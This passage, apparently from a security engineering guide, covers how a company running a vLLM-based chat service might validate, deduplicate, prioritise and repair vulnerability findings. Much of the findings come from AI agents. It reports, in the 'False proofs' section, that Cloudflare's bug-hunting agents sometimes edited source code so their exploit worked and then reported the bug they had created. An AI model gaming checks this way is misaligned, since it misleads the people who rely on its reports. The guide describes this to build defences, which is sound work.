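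Suppose the old filter lets through two of 200 dangerous requests and the quantised one lets through nine. If the two filters were equally good, each of the 11 failures would be equally likely to come from either one. A split at least this uneven would then happen about 6% of the time (a two-sided p-value of 0.06), so the difference is not significant by the usual 5% convention. But the observed failure rate has more than quadrupled, and the test does not show that the filter is unchanged. If the same rates appeared in 400 requests per filter, the p-value would be about 0.004.

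That calculation assumes the two filters received different requests. If both received the same 200, the team can use McNemar's test, which Kübler and colleagues recommend. It counts only the requests on which the two filters differ. If the new filter's nine failures include the old filter's two, seven requests got worse and none improved, and the p-value is 2 × (1/2)^7 = 0.016. If the failures don't overlap, nine got worse and two improved, and the p-value is 0.065. The totals are the same in both cases, so the team has to save the result for every request.

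**Repeated testing.** vLLM published 31 releases in eleven months. If the team tests each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^31, or about 80%. A sensible response to an alarm is to test again with new requests, preferably more of them, and block the release only if the second test also fails. The chance of wrongly blocking at least one of the 31 releases is then about 7%, because both tests would have to give a false alarm on the same release.

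Repeating a failed test until it passes makes a faulty fix more likely to get through. If a bad filter fails the test half the time and the team allows three attempts, the filter will pass seven times out of eight. The team also needs to compare each release with a fixed older version as well as the previous one. Otherwise the failure rate could rise by half a percentage point with each release without triggering an alarm.

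**Release thresholds.** A p-value measures the evidence for a change but not whether the new failure rate is acceptable. The team has to decide what rate is acceptable before the test. Suppose it will accept a true failure rate of up to 4% and wants 95% confidence that the rate is lower. With two failures in 200 requests, the rate could plausibly be as high as 3.1%, so the old filter passes. With nine, it could be as high as 7.7%, so the new filter fails whether the p-value was 0.04 or 0.06. A stricter limit needs more requests. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 requests, even if none of them fail.

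These figures apply only to requests like those in the test, and an attacker will look for different ones. The team should also read the nine failures individually. If one is a request that last month's filter repair was meant to block, the team should reopen that finding even if the filter meets the 4% limit.

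## Confirming findings and merging duplicates

Fuzzers, queries and AI agents produce findings faster than people can read them. Before an engineer at the chat service spends an afternoon on a finding, the team should know whether the flaw is real and whether someone has already recorded it.

Cloudflare splits this work between two systems. Its discovery system checks each finding before passing it to the Vulnerability Validation System, which merges duplicates and judges whether each remaining flaw matters in production. The validation system also accepts findings from another tool.

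### From cheap checks to costly ones

If checks reject findings independently, the total time is shortest when they run in increasing order of time per rejection, which is the time a check takes per finding divided by the share it rejects. Suppose 1,000 findings arrive, and one check takes a minute per finding and rejects 10%, while another takes 30 minutes and rejects half. The short check takes 10 minutes per rejection and the long one takes 60, so the short one goes first. That order takes 1,000 × 1 + 900 × 30 = 28,000 minutes, while the reverse takes 1,000 × 30 + 500 × 1 = 30,500.

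The chat service's checks follow roughly that order. In this example, an agent reports that a malformed safetensors adapter makes one of vLLM's GPU kernels write out of bounds.

1. **Does the cited code exist?** A script confirms that the file, function and line numbers are in the commit the agent scanned, and that the attached test and patch parse. This takes about a second and needs no AI model.
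2. **Does the reproducer work on unmodified code?** The orchestrator starts a clean container from the recorded commit, adds only the test, and runs it with a memory checker. This finding needs a GPU for a few minutes.
3. **Does the flaw cross a stated boundary?** The report has to name the attacker, here a tenant who uploads an adapter, and the boundary that fails. A second agent tries to disprove it, for instance by showing that the adapter checker would reject the file.
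4. **Is the flaw in the current code?** At vLLM's pace in June 2026, a 14-hour scan ends about 37 commits behind.
5. **Is it new?** The team compares the finding with its own records and with public advisories.

Cloudflare runs the fourth check on the latest version of the main branch, which suits a company that writes most of the code it deploys. The chat service runs vLLM, which it didn't write, so it should also test the version it has in production. If the flaw is no longer in vLLM's main branch but is still in production, the finding is a reason to upgrade.

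A pipeline can merge duplicates before confirming findings when proof takes a lot of work. Microsoft's *Defense at AI speed* (2026) describes MDASH, a scanning system with more than 100 specialised agents. One group of agents argues for and against each finding, then the system merges duplicates, then it tries to build an input that triggers the flaw. If ten findings describe one flaw, this order needs one proof instead of ten. But it merges findings that nobody has tested, so a real finding could be lost when it is merged with a false one. The chat service could merge early if it keeps every original report and tries the next one when the first fails.

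### False proofs

Cloudflare's agents sometimes produced exploits that ran successfully and proved nothing. Its rules address each kind.

| False proof | Rule against it |
|---|---|
| The agent edits the source code so that its exploit works, then reports the bug it has just created | The reproducer must be a test that runs on the original, untouched code |
| The test confirms something true by definition, such as "exec() executes things" | The agent must name the attacker and the broken boundary or assumption before it can file |
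| The exploit works, but only under a threat model that makes no sense | A separate agent tries to disprove the stated threat model and the exploit |

Cloudflare enforces the second rule by ordering the report's fields so that the agent has to write the threat model first. The rule also removes reports that a user with write permission on a database can write to it. The chat service can go a little further by having the agent choose from the three attackers and boundaries the team has already defined.

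A test on unmodified code can still mislead if it runs that code in isolation. In Cloudflare's example of a good proof, an agent compiles a parsing loop of about thirty lines, runs it with memory protection on, and shows that it reads from the wrong place. Compiled alone, the loop lacks any checks its callers make, the same problem cuFuzz had with direct kernel calls. The final proof for the adapter finding should therefore start with an upload to the adapter checker. The test should also load a normal adapter as a control, because if that fails too, the test environment is probably broken.

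A finding without a working reproducer can still be a real flaw. Some flaws need hardware that the sandbox lacks, and others appear only sometimes, so they can fail a replay rule such as GRIEF's. Cloudflare's advice in its post to treat findings without a working reproducer as fake is therefore too strict as a general rule. Its own accounts include a category for plausible findings that need manual reproduction.

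Microsoft had trouble proving findings in CLFS, a Windows component that reads and writes log files. Many looked convincing until someone tried to build a log file that triggered them. Microsoft's engineers wrote a plugin that encodes the file's layout and the checks it must pass, so that the agents could build valid files to test a suspected flaw. The chat service's engineers could write a similar tool for safetensors adapters. Without one, an agent might abandon a real kernel flaw because it could not write a valid file header.

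### What remained of 20,799 candidates

Cloudflare published its running totals in June 2026, which give the share of findings kept at each step.

| Step | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation in the discovery system | 20,799 | 12,057 | 58% |
| Adding findings from another tool | 12,057 | 13,841 | – |
| Merging duplicates | 13,841 | 8,399 | 61% |
| Removing misfiled and low-risk items | 8,399 | 7,245 | 86% |

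The 8,742 candidates that dropped out at the first step include duplicates, findings that need manual reproduction, and bugs that Cloudflare sent elsewhere, so not all of them were false. Cloudflare tells its hunting agents to over-report because several small weaknesses can combine into a serious attack.

Cloudflare says the whole process reduces lifetime candidates by roughly 65%, which matches 7,245 remaining out of 20,799. But the 7,245 include some of the 1,784 findings from the other tool, so between 26% and 35% of the discovery system's own candidates reached an engineering team, depending on how many of the other tool's findings survived. The post does not report how many of the 7,245 the engineers then found to be wrong.

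Merging duplicates removed nearly five times as many findings as the last step did, probably because Cloudflare scans the same repositories repeatedly. In Cloudflare's example of a single pass over a 30,000-line repository, 100 raw findings become 80 distinct bugs. A team that is just starting will therefore have fewer duplicates and can postpone most of the tooling for merging them.

### The MDASH pilot

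*Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft used much more human checking and reduced thousands of raw findings from MDASH to 99 private reports for six open-source projects. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, there was fewer than one report for every twenty findings.

According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), Microsoft's MAI Cyber model ran the first scan and GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab then checked the findings by hand and worked out a specific repair for each real flaw before anyone contacted the maintainers.

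The manual checks took about two days per project on average, but it is unclear whether that means one person's time or the whole team's. Over six projects, one person working eight-hour days would have spent about an hour per final report, while seven people would have spent nearly seven hours between them. Both figures include time spent on findings that the researchers rejected.

By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding a security report usually takes 30 minutes to an hour, and that the checked reports made the work much more efficient. At that rate, reading 2,000 unfiltered findings would have taken the six projects at least 1,000 hours. Alpha-Omega's *Handling Your First GHSA* points out that unpaid volunteers do much of this work. A Netty maintainer said that the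 bottleneck was now the maintainers' limited time for repairs, rather than finding flaws.

A fix is good evidence that a maintainer accepted the report, so at least 56% of the reports were probably sound. The other 44 may have been pending or in dispute. MDASH has a similar record on Linux, where Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 merged fixes from 59 reports (64%) and 33 CVEs.

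The pilot had no comparison group, and Microsoft announced a new version of its security model at the same time, so the maintainers' praise is weak evidence of how much effort the checking saved. None of the six projects is an inference engine. The closest to the chat service are ImageMagick, which processes images, and AutoGPT and FastMCP, which are used to build AI agents and their tools.

### When two crashes have the same cause

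A fuzzer can trigger the same flaw thousands of times. The usual way to group crashes is by call stack, the list of functions that were running when the program stopped. Stack-trace hashing computes a hash of the names of the most recent few functions on that list and treats crashes with the same hash as one flaw.

Suppose a function called `unpack` corrupts a tensor and passes it to `copy`, which passes it to `multiply`, where the server crashes. Chat and batch requests both use `unpack`. Another function, `resize`, has a separate flaw and also passes corrupted tensors to `copy`.

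| Crash | Functions, most recent first |
|---|---|
| Chat request, first flaw | `multiply`, `copy`, `unpack`, `chat` |
| Batch request, first flaw | `multiply`, `copy`, `unpack`, `batch` |
| Chat request, second flaw | `multiply`, `copy`, `resize`, `chat` |

Hashing three functions from each stack trace correctly groups the crashes into two flaws. Hashing four splits the first flaw in two, so the team counts three flaws. Hashing only two merges all the crashes into one record, which the team may close after repairing `unpack` without looking at `resize`.

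*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) measured both errors on cxxfilt, a program that decodes C++ function names. The researchers built 812 versions of it and ran 57,142 crashing inputs on each one to see which fix stopped which crash. They identified nine bugs. Hashing the top three functions on the call stack produced 595 groups, about 66 times the number of bugs, and a single bug accounted for 362 of them. Grouping by the code each input reached, as the fuzzer AFL does, was far worse, producing 57,044 supposedly unique crashes.

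About 16% of the hashes also covered more than one bug. One bug had only two crashing inputs, and both shared their hashes with other bugs, so a team that kept one example per hash could easily have lost it. Losing a bug is a more serious error than creating an extra group, which only adds some reading time. These figures come from one small program, and the rates for an inference engine could be quite different.

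Timing makes stack traces less reliable for identifying duplicates. *FirmReBugger* (2026) gives a firmware example in which an interrupt arrives slightly later and adds an extra function to the stack, so one bug looks like two. The paper also describes overflows in two different buffers that corrupt the same variable, so they look like a single bug.

The stack from a GPU crash may point to an unrelated function, because the CPU usually starts a kernel and carries on with other work before an error surfaces. Before comparing stacks from GPU crashes, the team should replay the crashes with `CUDA_LAUNCH_BLOCKING=1`, which makes the program wait for each kernel to finish.

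*GPTrace* (2025) uses a language model to turn stack traces and memory-error reports into vectors, then groups crashes whose vectors are close together. In its tests, it rarely split or merged bugs wrongly, while a hashing tool split them over tiny differences in the trace. It also needs only data that fuzzing already produces. The recommended setting for Igor, an alternative, is 15 minutes of extra fuzzing per crashing input, which would take 2,500 machine-hours for 10,000 crashes. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018) describes RETracer, which follows data backwards from the crash and produced far fewer groups than stack hashing did on the same crashes.

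### One fix as the test

All of these methods rely on guessing the cause from the symptoms. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* gives a more direct definition, in which two inputs reveal the same bug if the same minimal fix stops both crashes. Cloudflare's agents attach a proposed patch to every confirmed finding. If the chat service did the same, it could check for duplicates before anyone merges a repair by applying the patch for finding A and running the reproducer for finding B. If B still fails, the two findings stay separate.

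The test patch has to be minimal because a broad one also blocks other flaws. If the patch switched prompt embeddings off, as vLLM's first fix did, every flaw in that feature would look like a duplicate.

Variants should also stay separate. A single record for vLLM's three text-pattern libraries, for example, might have been closed after only two were repaired. The team should link such findings so that whoever repairs one sees the others, but each needs its own reproducer and state. After repairing merged findings, the team should rerun every saved reproducer and open a new record for any that still triggers the flaw.

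### Short candidate lists

Many findings from AI agents have no crash to compare. One agent might report that vLLM drops a tenant's cache salt during tool use, and another that two tenants can share cached text. Someone has to read both reports, and perhaps the code, to see that one fix would resolve both. Cloudflare found that matching text or file paths was not enough, and used dedicated agents to find duplicates.

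Asking an agent to compare every pair of findings soon becomes too expensive, because n findings form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and 10,000 findings form 49,995,000. Cloudflare avoids this with an inverted index, which lists the findings that mention each file, function, trust boundary or unusual word. When a new finding mentions `cache_salt`, ordinary code looks up that entry to produce a short list of likely matches. An agent reads only those and decides whether one fix would close several.

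If each finding is compared only with a short list of ten others, 10,000 findings need at most 100,000 comparisons, instead of about 50 million for every possible pair. At an assumed cost of one cent per comparison, the bill falls from about $500,000 to at most $1,000. The saving grows with the collection, because doubling the number of findings roughly quadruples the pairs but only doubles the comparisons from short lists.

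The index can miss duplicates that share no entries. In the salt example, the salt might not appear in the second report, although both reports should be listed under the boundary between tenants. A missed duplicate wastes some of an engineer's time, but a false merge can hide a flaw, so the agent should link uncertain pairs instead of merging them.

### Findings rejected by mistake

Cloudflare does not claim to know how many bugs its system misses, since nobody has a complete list of the bugs in a codebase. It is easier to estimate how many flaws the system found and then wrongly rejected, because the team has every rejected report and can check a sample, though few teams seem to do this.

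The rejection rate alone is a poor guide to the quality of findings. Cloudflare's initial rejection rate fell from 40% to 11%, which the company attributes to better background information from its recon agents. That may be right, but a validator that had become too lenient would also reject fewer findings. Distinguishing between these explanations requires rechecking individual findings.

Suppose the chat service rejects 2,000 findings in a quarter. It rechecks a random sample from each reason for rejection, with these invented results.

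| Reason | Rejected | Rechecked | Wrongly rejected | Estimate for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No working reproducer | 800 | 50 | 4 | 64 |
| Duplicate | 600 | 50 | 1 | 12 |
| No boundary crossed | 400 | 50 | 1 | 8 |
| Cited code does not exist | 200 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate is 84 lost findings, or about 4% of the rejects. It is rough because, with four errors in 50, the true number in the first row could plausibly be from 18 to 154. Still, the table shows where to look first. At half an hour each, the 160 checks take 80 hours, so a small team might recheck only the first row every quarter and the others once a year.

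A reviewer who rechecks findings that the validator rejected should not see the original verdicts. Mixing in some accepted findings also helps, because otherwise the reviewer will expect every finding to be false. The reviewer also needs the service's threat model, or they may dismiss a leak between tenants that vLLM's developers would not count as a flaw.

A quicker test uses flaws that the team has already confirmed and repaired. The team rewrites 40 of them as new reports, gives the validator these reports with the old vulnerable code, and counts how many it rejects. The team can repeat this whenever it changes the validator's model or instructions. Private flaws work best, because the model may have been trained on public CVEs. Microsoft tests MDASH on an unpublished driver with planted flaws for the same reason. The test probably understates how often the validator rejects real flaws,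 because the flaws people have confirmed are likely to be the easier ones, so it can't replace the random sample.

When a recheck finds a mistake, the team should look for other findings that failed for the same reason. If the four lost findings in the first row all needed two GPUs and the sandbox had only one, the team can search the other rejected reports for that requirement and rerun the matches on a machine with two GPUs.

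## Deciding what to fix first

Suppose the chat service's engineers receive 40 confirmed findings a week, and each takes two hours of their time. That is 80 hours of work, but they have only 60, so they finish 30 findings and the backlog grows by ten a week. After six weeks it holds 60 findings, or two weeks' work, and engineers who take findings in order of arrival can no longer finish a new one within 14 days. After a year the backlog holds 520. Ranking doesn't add hours, but it determines whether the dangerous findings are the ones left waiting.

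Four public resources can help decide which flaws to fix first. CVSS rates how severe a flaw is, EPSS estimates how likely attackers are to exploit it, a US government list records flaws that attackers have already exploited, and SSVC uses a decision tree to recommend an action. EPSS and the government list cover only published CVEs, so they don't include flaws the pipeline has just discovered.

### CVSS and severity

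FIRST, an association of security response teams, maintains the *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), which scores flaws from 0 to 10 and divides its inputs into four groups. The Base group covers qualities of the flaw that stay the same over time and across installations, such as whether an attacker needs an account and what damage follows. The Threat group covers what changes over time, mainly whether working attacks exist. The Environmental group adapts the score to one organisation, and the Supplemental group adds background without changing the score.

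Many records still use version 3.1, which has simpler arithmetic. For a flaw whose direct effects stay within the vulnerable component, the Base score is

8.22 × V × D × P × U + 6.42 × (1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A))

rounded up to one decimal place. The first half measures how easy the attack is: V is the route to the flaw, D the difficulty, P the privileges the attacker needs, and U whether another user has to do something. The second half measures the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability.

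GCVE's *CVE-2025-62426* (2025) describes a vLLM flaw that lets a customer's request block the server for long periods. The attack works over the network (0.85), is not difficult (0.77), needs an ordinary account (0.62) and needs no help from another user (0.85), which gives an exploitability score of 2.835. The flaw affects only availability, which receives the highest rating of 0.56, so the impact score is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. The two scores add up to 6.43, which rounds up to 6.5.

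That calculation does not account for whether anyone is attacking the flaw or who can connect to the server in a particular company. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes the Base score as worst-case severity and strongly recommends adding the Threat and Environmental metric groups. NIST's *Vulnerability Metrics* states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk." Cisco's security research group, Talos, finds that most teams still prioritise in the wrong way, using CVSS by default.

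*Security Check-in Quick Hits* (Trent, 2026) reports that on 20 November 2026 the US government added four flaws to its list after confirming that attackers were using them. Three scored 9.8, but the fourth, in an SAP business portal, scored only 6.5, the same as the vLLM flaw. A team working strictly from the highest score down would have left the SAP flaw until very late.

### EPSS and the list of exploited flaws

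The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that somebody will exploit a published CVE in the next 30 days. In April 2026, SANS Internet Storm Center described the model as a machine-learning system with about 1,400 input signals, including exploit databases, threat reports, activity on criminal forums and the CVE's own record. Version 5 followed in June. FIRST publishes the scores. According to Empirical Security's *EPSS Models*, the company generates them and updates them hourly for its business customers and daily for everyone else.

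On 3 May 2026, the vLLM flaw had an EPSS score of 0.00089, or about a 1 in 1,100 chance of exploitation, which was higher than roughly a quarter of all scored CVEs. The score covers attacks anywhere in the world, so it is the same for a company that has disabled the affected feature as for one that offers it to anonymous users. It also does not estimate how much harm an attack would cause.

Low scores also add up. If a company has 100 unpatched CVEs with a score of 0.02 each, and the exploitation of each is independent of the others, the chance that attackers somewhere exploit at least one within a month is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87%.

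A fair comparison of EPSS with CVSS has to hold something constant, such as coverage, the share of exploited flaws that a rule selects. Suppose attackers will exploit 500 of 10,000 flaws next month. One rule selects 5,000 flaws, including 400 of the 500, while another selects 1,000 and also includes 400. Both have 80% coverage, but the second creates a fifth of the work. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) makes this kind of comparison, using evidence of about 12,000 vulnerabilities exploited every month. EPSS should do well in such a test because it is trained on past attacks, while a CVSS Base score doesn't change when attacks begin.

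Jacobs helped to build EPSS, however, and the main figure for the current version also comes from its makers. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a 23% improvement over the previous EPSS model across all kinds of software. Inference engines account for a tiny share of CVEs, so the model could improve greatly overall and still predict attacks on vLLM poorly. An older assessment by CERT/CC discusses when EPSS is appropriate, but it concerns version 2, from February 2022.

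The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has kept the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue since 2021. It lists CVEs that attackers are known to have used, so an entry is a strong reason to act. A CVE's absence is much weaker evidence that attackers aren't using it. Jacobs's data includes exploitation attempts against 12,000 flaws a month, far more than KEV lists, although many of those attempts may be crude or unsuccessful.

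Some public flaws appear in neither aid. On 5 October 2026, Empirical Security counted at least 1,983 CVE identifiers that had a public advisory but no record in the official CVE List. A tool that reads only the CVE List would have missed all of them, including some with known exploits.

### A decision tree instead of a score

CERT/CC criticised CVSS in 2018 and published its alternative, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), the following year. An SSVC user answers a few questions, and a decision tree maps each combination of answers to an action without adding up weights. Different organisations can use different trees.

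In June 2026, CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026) ordered US civilian agencies to set repair deadlines based on four questions: whether the flaw is in KEV, whether the machine is publicly exposed, whether an attacker can automate the whole attack, and whether a successful attack gives partial or total control. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* turns the directive into a decision tree.

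| Publicly exposed | Automatable | Technical impact | Not in KEV | In KEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next system upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |
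| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with a forensic check |

"Total" includes disclosure of all the information on the system. The forensic check looks for signs that an attacker got in before the repair.

CISA publishes its answers to three of the questions for every CVE, and the organisation has to work out the exposure itself. For the vLLM flaw that blocks the server, CISA's answers are "not automatable" and "partial", so a public service has 60 days to fix it if the flaw is not in KEV. "Not automatable" is surprising, because an attacker with an account can easily automate sending the same request again. Changing that answer to "automatable" would cut the deadline to 14 days. FedRAMP (2026), the US programme that certifies cloud services for government use, has a stricter rule that suits the chat service better. It treats an attack as automatable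 unless there is evidence that it isn't.

Whether a machine is exposed is also open to argument, as runZero, which sells tools for finding exposed machines, points out. Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, reports that agencies must tag every asset that outsiders can reach at a routable internet address. The chat service's GPU machines have no such address, so by that test they are not exposed. FedRAMP's test is whether an attack on the flaw could arrive over the internet, and for the GPU machines it plainly could, because the gateway passes them text and images from the public all day.

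SSVC makes no predictions, so a team can't measure its accuracy as it can with EPSS, but it can test whether two engineers give the same answers for the same finding. If they often disagree about exposure, the exposure question needs better wording.

### Fewer scores from the US database

Many scanners take their severity scores from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US standards institute NIST runs. Until 15 April 2026, NIST tried to analyse every CVE, adding a severity score and a list of affected products (NIST, 2026). It now gives priority to flaws in KEV, flaws affecting federal systems, and flaws in software that a 2021 executive order classes as critical (eSecurity Planet, *NIST Scales Back Vulnerability Scoring in 2026 as CVE Volume Surges*, 2026). Other CVEs still appear in the database, labelled "Lowest Priority".

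NIST has stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that issued the CVE has already provided one. It moved its backlog of unanalysed CVEs from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, but anyone can email NIST to request analysis of a particular CVE.

The reason is the volume of submissions, which rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed a record of nearly 42,000 CVEs in 2025, but this year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November (Abdullahi, 2026, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). At last year's pace, NIST would cover well under half of them. In August, it asked for ideas on modernising the National Vulnerability Database for AI-driven research (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*).

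The change may be smaller for vLLM than it sounds. In December 2025, the NVD record for the flaw that blocks the server already had only one score, which came from GitHub, where vLLM publishes its advisories. The team should store the source of each score and treat a missing score as unknown, because a script that reads a blank as zero would put an unscored flaw at the bottom of the queue.

### Four findings in two orders

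Suppose the pipeline has confirmed four findings in the chat service.

- An attacker who can connect to a channel between GPU machines can run code on them, as in CVE-2025-47277. The channel is on an isolated network.
- A customer can make the server fetch an image from an internal address, including the one that supplies the server's cloud credentials. Those credentials open the storage that holds every tenant's data.
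- A customer's requests can corrupt another tenant's answers, the kind of fault that GRIEF was built to find.
- A function in a library crashes on malformed data, but the service only ever calls it with fixed values from its own code.

The second score below, 7.5, is the one The Hacker News (2026) reports for a similar flaw in another engine, LMDeploy. The others are illustrative and follow the version 3.1 formula.

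The team sets deadlines using CISA's tree with two changes. It first checks whether outside data can reach a finding, and if none can, the fix waits for the next upgrade. It also counts a finding as exposed if any of the service's three attackers could reach it today without something else failing first. None of the findings has a CVE, so only the "Not in KEV" column applies. The team follows FedRAMP in assuming that attacks are automatable.

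| Finding | CVSS | Place by CVSS | Reachable | Exposed | Impact | Deadline | Place by tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code execution between nodes | 9.8 | 1 | Yes | No | Total | 60 days | 3 |
| Request forgery | 7.5 | 2 (tied) | Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 1 |
| Library crash | 7.5 | 2 (tied) | No | – | – | Next upgrade | 4 |
| Corrupted answers | 5.3 | 4 | Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 2 |

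The code execution flaw falls from first to third because an attacker would have to get past the firewall before using it. If the team uses the CVSS Environmental group to record that only machines on the same network can connect, the score falls only from 9.8 to 8.8, which is still the highest of the four. The 60-day deadline depends on the firewall blocking connections from other networks, so the team has to keep running its connection tests from those networks. If a connection succeeds, the finding becomes exposed and the deadline drops to three days.

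Request forgery moves to first place because its CVSS score counts only the data the attacker can read through the flaw, while the team also considers what the stolen credentials would give access to. Whether that access amounts to "total" impact is a judgement. If the credentials gave access to nothing important, the impact would be "partial" and the deadline would be 14 days.

The library crash had tied with request forgery because the formula weights a complete loss of availability the same as a complete loss of confidentiality. The crash drops to last place because no outsider can trigger it. The team should record why the function is unreachable and add a test that fails if new code passes customers' data to it.

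The corrupted-answers flaw rises from last to second. Its CVSS score is low because the attack needs an account and some luck with timing, and affects only integrity. But any customer can try it repeatedly, and it breaks the tenant separation that the company sells. If tests showed that nobody could trigger the flaw reliably, the tree would give it 60 days, the same as the code execution flaw. It should still be fixed first, because it doesn't depend on a firewall failing.

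A weighted average handles these cases less well. Czarniak offers a sample formula with three scores from 0 to 100:

0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Severity is the CVSS Base score times ten. The asset score is 100 for an internet-facing system that holds customer data, and the threat score is 25 for a complex, theoretical attack. The library crash therefore gets 15 + 40 + 10 = 65, and the corrupted answers get 10.6 + 40 + 10 = 60.6. The crash ranks higher even though no customer can cause it, because the asset score describes the whole server and doesn't reflect whether customers can reach this function. Adjusting the weights, as Czarniak intends teams to do, won't fix this, because the two findings differ only in severity. A team that prefers the formula should remove unreachable findings before applying it.

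### How quickly attackers act

Czarniak also cites Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* report, which gives a mean time-to-exploit of −7 days. On average, exploitation began seven days before the patch was released.

The figure covers only flaws that attackers exploited, which are a small minority, and a mean doesn't show how widely the times vary. For example, if attackers exploited one flaw 60 days before its patch and four others 0, 5, 8 and 12 days after theirs, the mean would be −7 days, even though only one of the five was exploited before its patch. The median would be five days after the patch. The mean alone therefore doesn't support Czarniak's interpretation that exploitation often comes a week before a patch exists. The figure does show that a substantial amount of exploitation happens before a patch is available.

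Other measurements start from disclosure. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the main finding of a study by the security company Rapid7 covering the third quarter of 2026. Disclosure dates can be inaccurate, however. *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records* (Gooding, 2026) traces the errors to an old system that MITRE plans to retire in 2027. A one-day error hardly affects an interval measured in months but can make one measured in hours useless.

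The best-documented case among inference engines is LMDeploy, from Shanghai AI Laboratory. *CVE-2026-33626* (2026), by the cloud security company Sysdig, reports that LMDeploy's image loader fetched any address a user supplied without checking whether it was internal. Sysdig set up decoy servers (honeypots) to record attacks and saw the first attempt to exploit the flaw at 03:35 UTC on 22 April 2026.

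| Starting point | Time (UTC) | Time until the first observed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in LMDeploy's own repository | 18 April, 15:09 | 3 days 12 hours 26 minutes |
| Record in the NVD | 20 April, 21:16 | 1 day 6 hours 19 minutes |
| Advisory on GitHub's main page | 21 April, 15:04 | 12 hours 31 minutes |

Sysdig uses the last of these, because people can't easily search the advisories in individual repositories. An attacker who watched LMDeploy's repository could have started three days earlier. Sysdig would not have seen such an attack, because it set up its decoy, a vulnerable LMDeploy server, only after the main advisory appeared. So 12 and a half hours is the delay before the first attack on this decoy, and real servers may have had more or less time.

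The attacker made ten requests over eight minutes, using the image loader to look for cloud credentials, databases and other internal services. No exploit code was public. Sysdig thinks the advisory gave enough detail to build the attack, since it named the file, the parameter and the missing check, and argues that a language model can now turn such a description into an attack.

The public aids would have given little warning. The flaw's CVSS score was 7.5, which many teams would queue behind every 9.8. It was not in KEV when Sysdig published its report. Free EPSS scores update once a day, so at most one update could have fallen between the main advisory and the attack. LMDeploy was not an obvious target either, since it had about a tenth of vLLM's following on GitHub. The team running the chat service can't assume attackers will overlook it just because inference engines are a specialised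 product.

### What this means for repair deadlines

A three-day deadline is nearly six times as long as the delay Sysdig measured, and most organisations take far longer than three days to patch. According to Verizon's yearly study of data breaches, cited by Heaton (2026) in *Patching by severity is over. Here's what replaces it*, organisations fully repaired only 26% of KEV flaws last year, and the median time to patch rose from 32 to 43 days. runZero calls a three-day turnaround across large federal networks "Herculean" but necessary.

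CISA sometimes allows even less time. *CISA gives federal agencies until Thursday to address exploited PHP flaws* (DiMolfetta, 2026) was written on a Tuesday, two days before the deadline. Agencies have to apply the new directive's timelines to all their vulnerabilities from 7 December 2026. The directive doesn't bind a private company like the one behind the chat service, but a company that sells to the government may find similar terms in its contracts.

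An exposed flaw should have two deadlines, a few hours to block the attack and a few days to repair the code. Shortening every deadline instead would make engineers hurry over findings that could safely wait. FedRAMP's rules let a provider reduce a flaw's exposure until an attacker can no longer automate the attack or reach the flaw from the internet, and the provider may then not need a full repair. The chat service should be stricter and mark the finding as mitigated, which keeps the repair on its list.

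For the LMDeploy flaw, Sysdig suggests using a proxy to remove image addresses from requests, or turning off image models altogether. Either change takes minutes, but customers lose a feature for a few days. Sysdig also recommends letting inference servers connect only to model storage and logging systems, and setting the cloud platform to refuse simple requests for credentials. These measures are more valuable because they work before anyone has heard of the flaw. If attackers arrive a week before the patch, no repair deadline can help, and limits like these are the main defence.

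When a repair is late, someone may also have exploited the flaw already. CISA requires a forensic check only for certain flaws in KEV. Before old logs expire, the chat service should search them for signs that anyone exploited each exposed flaw with total impact, including those its own pipeline discovered. Request forgery is simple to search for, because an inference server should never connect to the credentials address on a customer's behalf.

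The team won't meet any of these deadlines if the backlog keeps growing by ten findings a week. Checking reachability first can save enough time to prevent that. Suppose 12 of the 40 weekly findings are unreachable, and an engineer can establish this and record the reason in 15 minutes per finding. Those 12 then take three hours instead of 24. The other 28 take 56 hours, so the week's work takes 59 of the 60 available hours. One busy week would still start a new backlog, so the team needs some spare hours or an agreement in advance that findings with 60-day deadlines will wait.

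## Reporting flaws and repairing them

Suppose the chat service's team has confirmed that the company's own gateway sends some requests without a tenant's cache salt, and that a safetensors adapter makes one of vLLM's GPU kernels write out of bounds.

The company can repair the gateway itself. An engineer writes the fix and a test, a colleague reviews both, and the new gateway may be in production the same day. The kernel belongs to vLLM, so the company has to report the flaw and work with the maintainers. It can patch its own copy in the meantime, but it would have to reapply that patch to a new release about every eleven days, and everyone else who runs vLLM would still be exposed.

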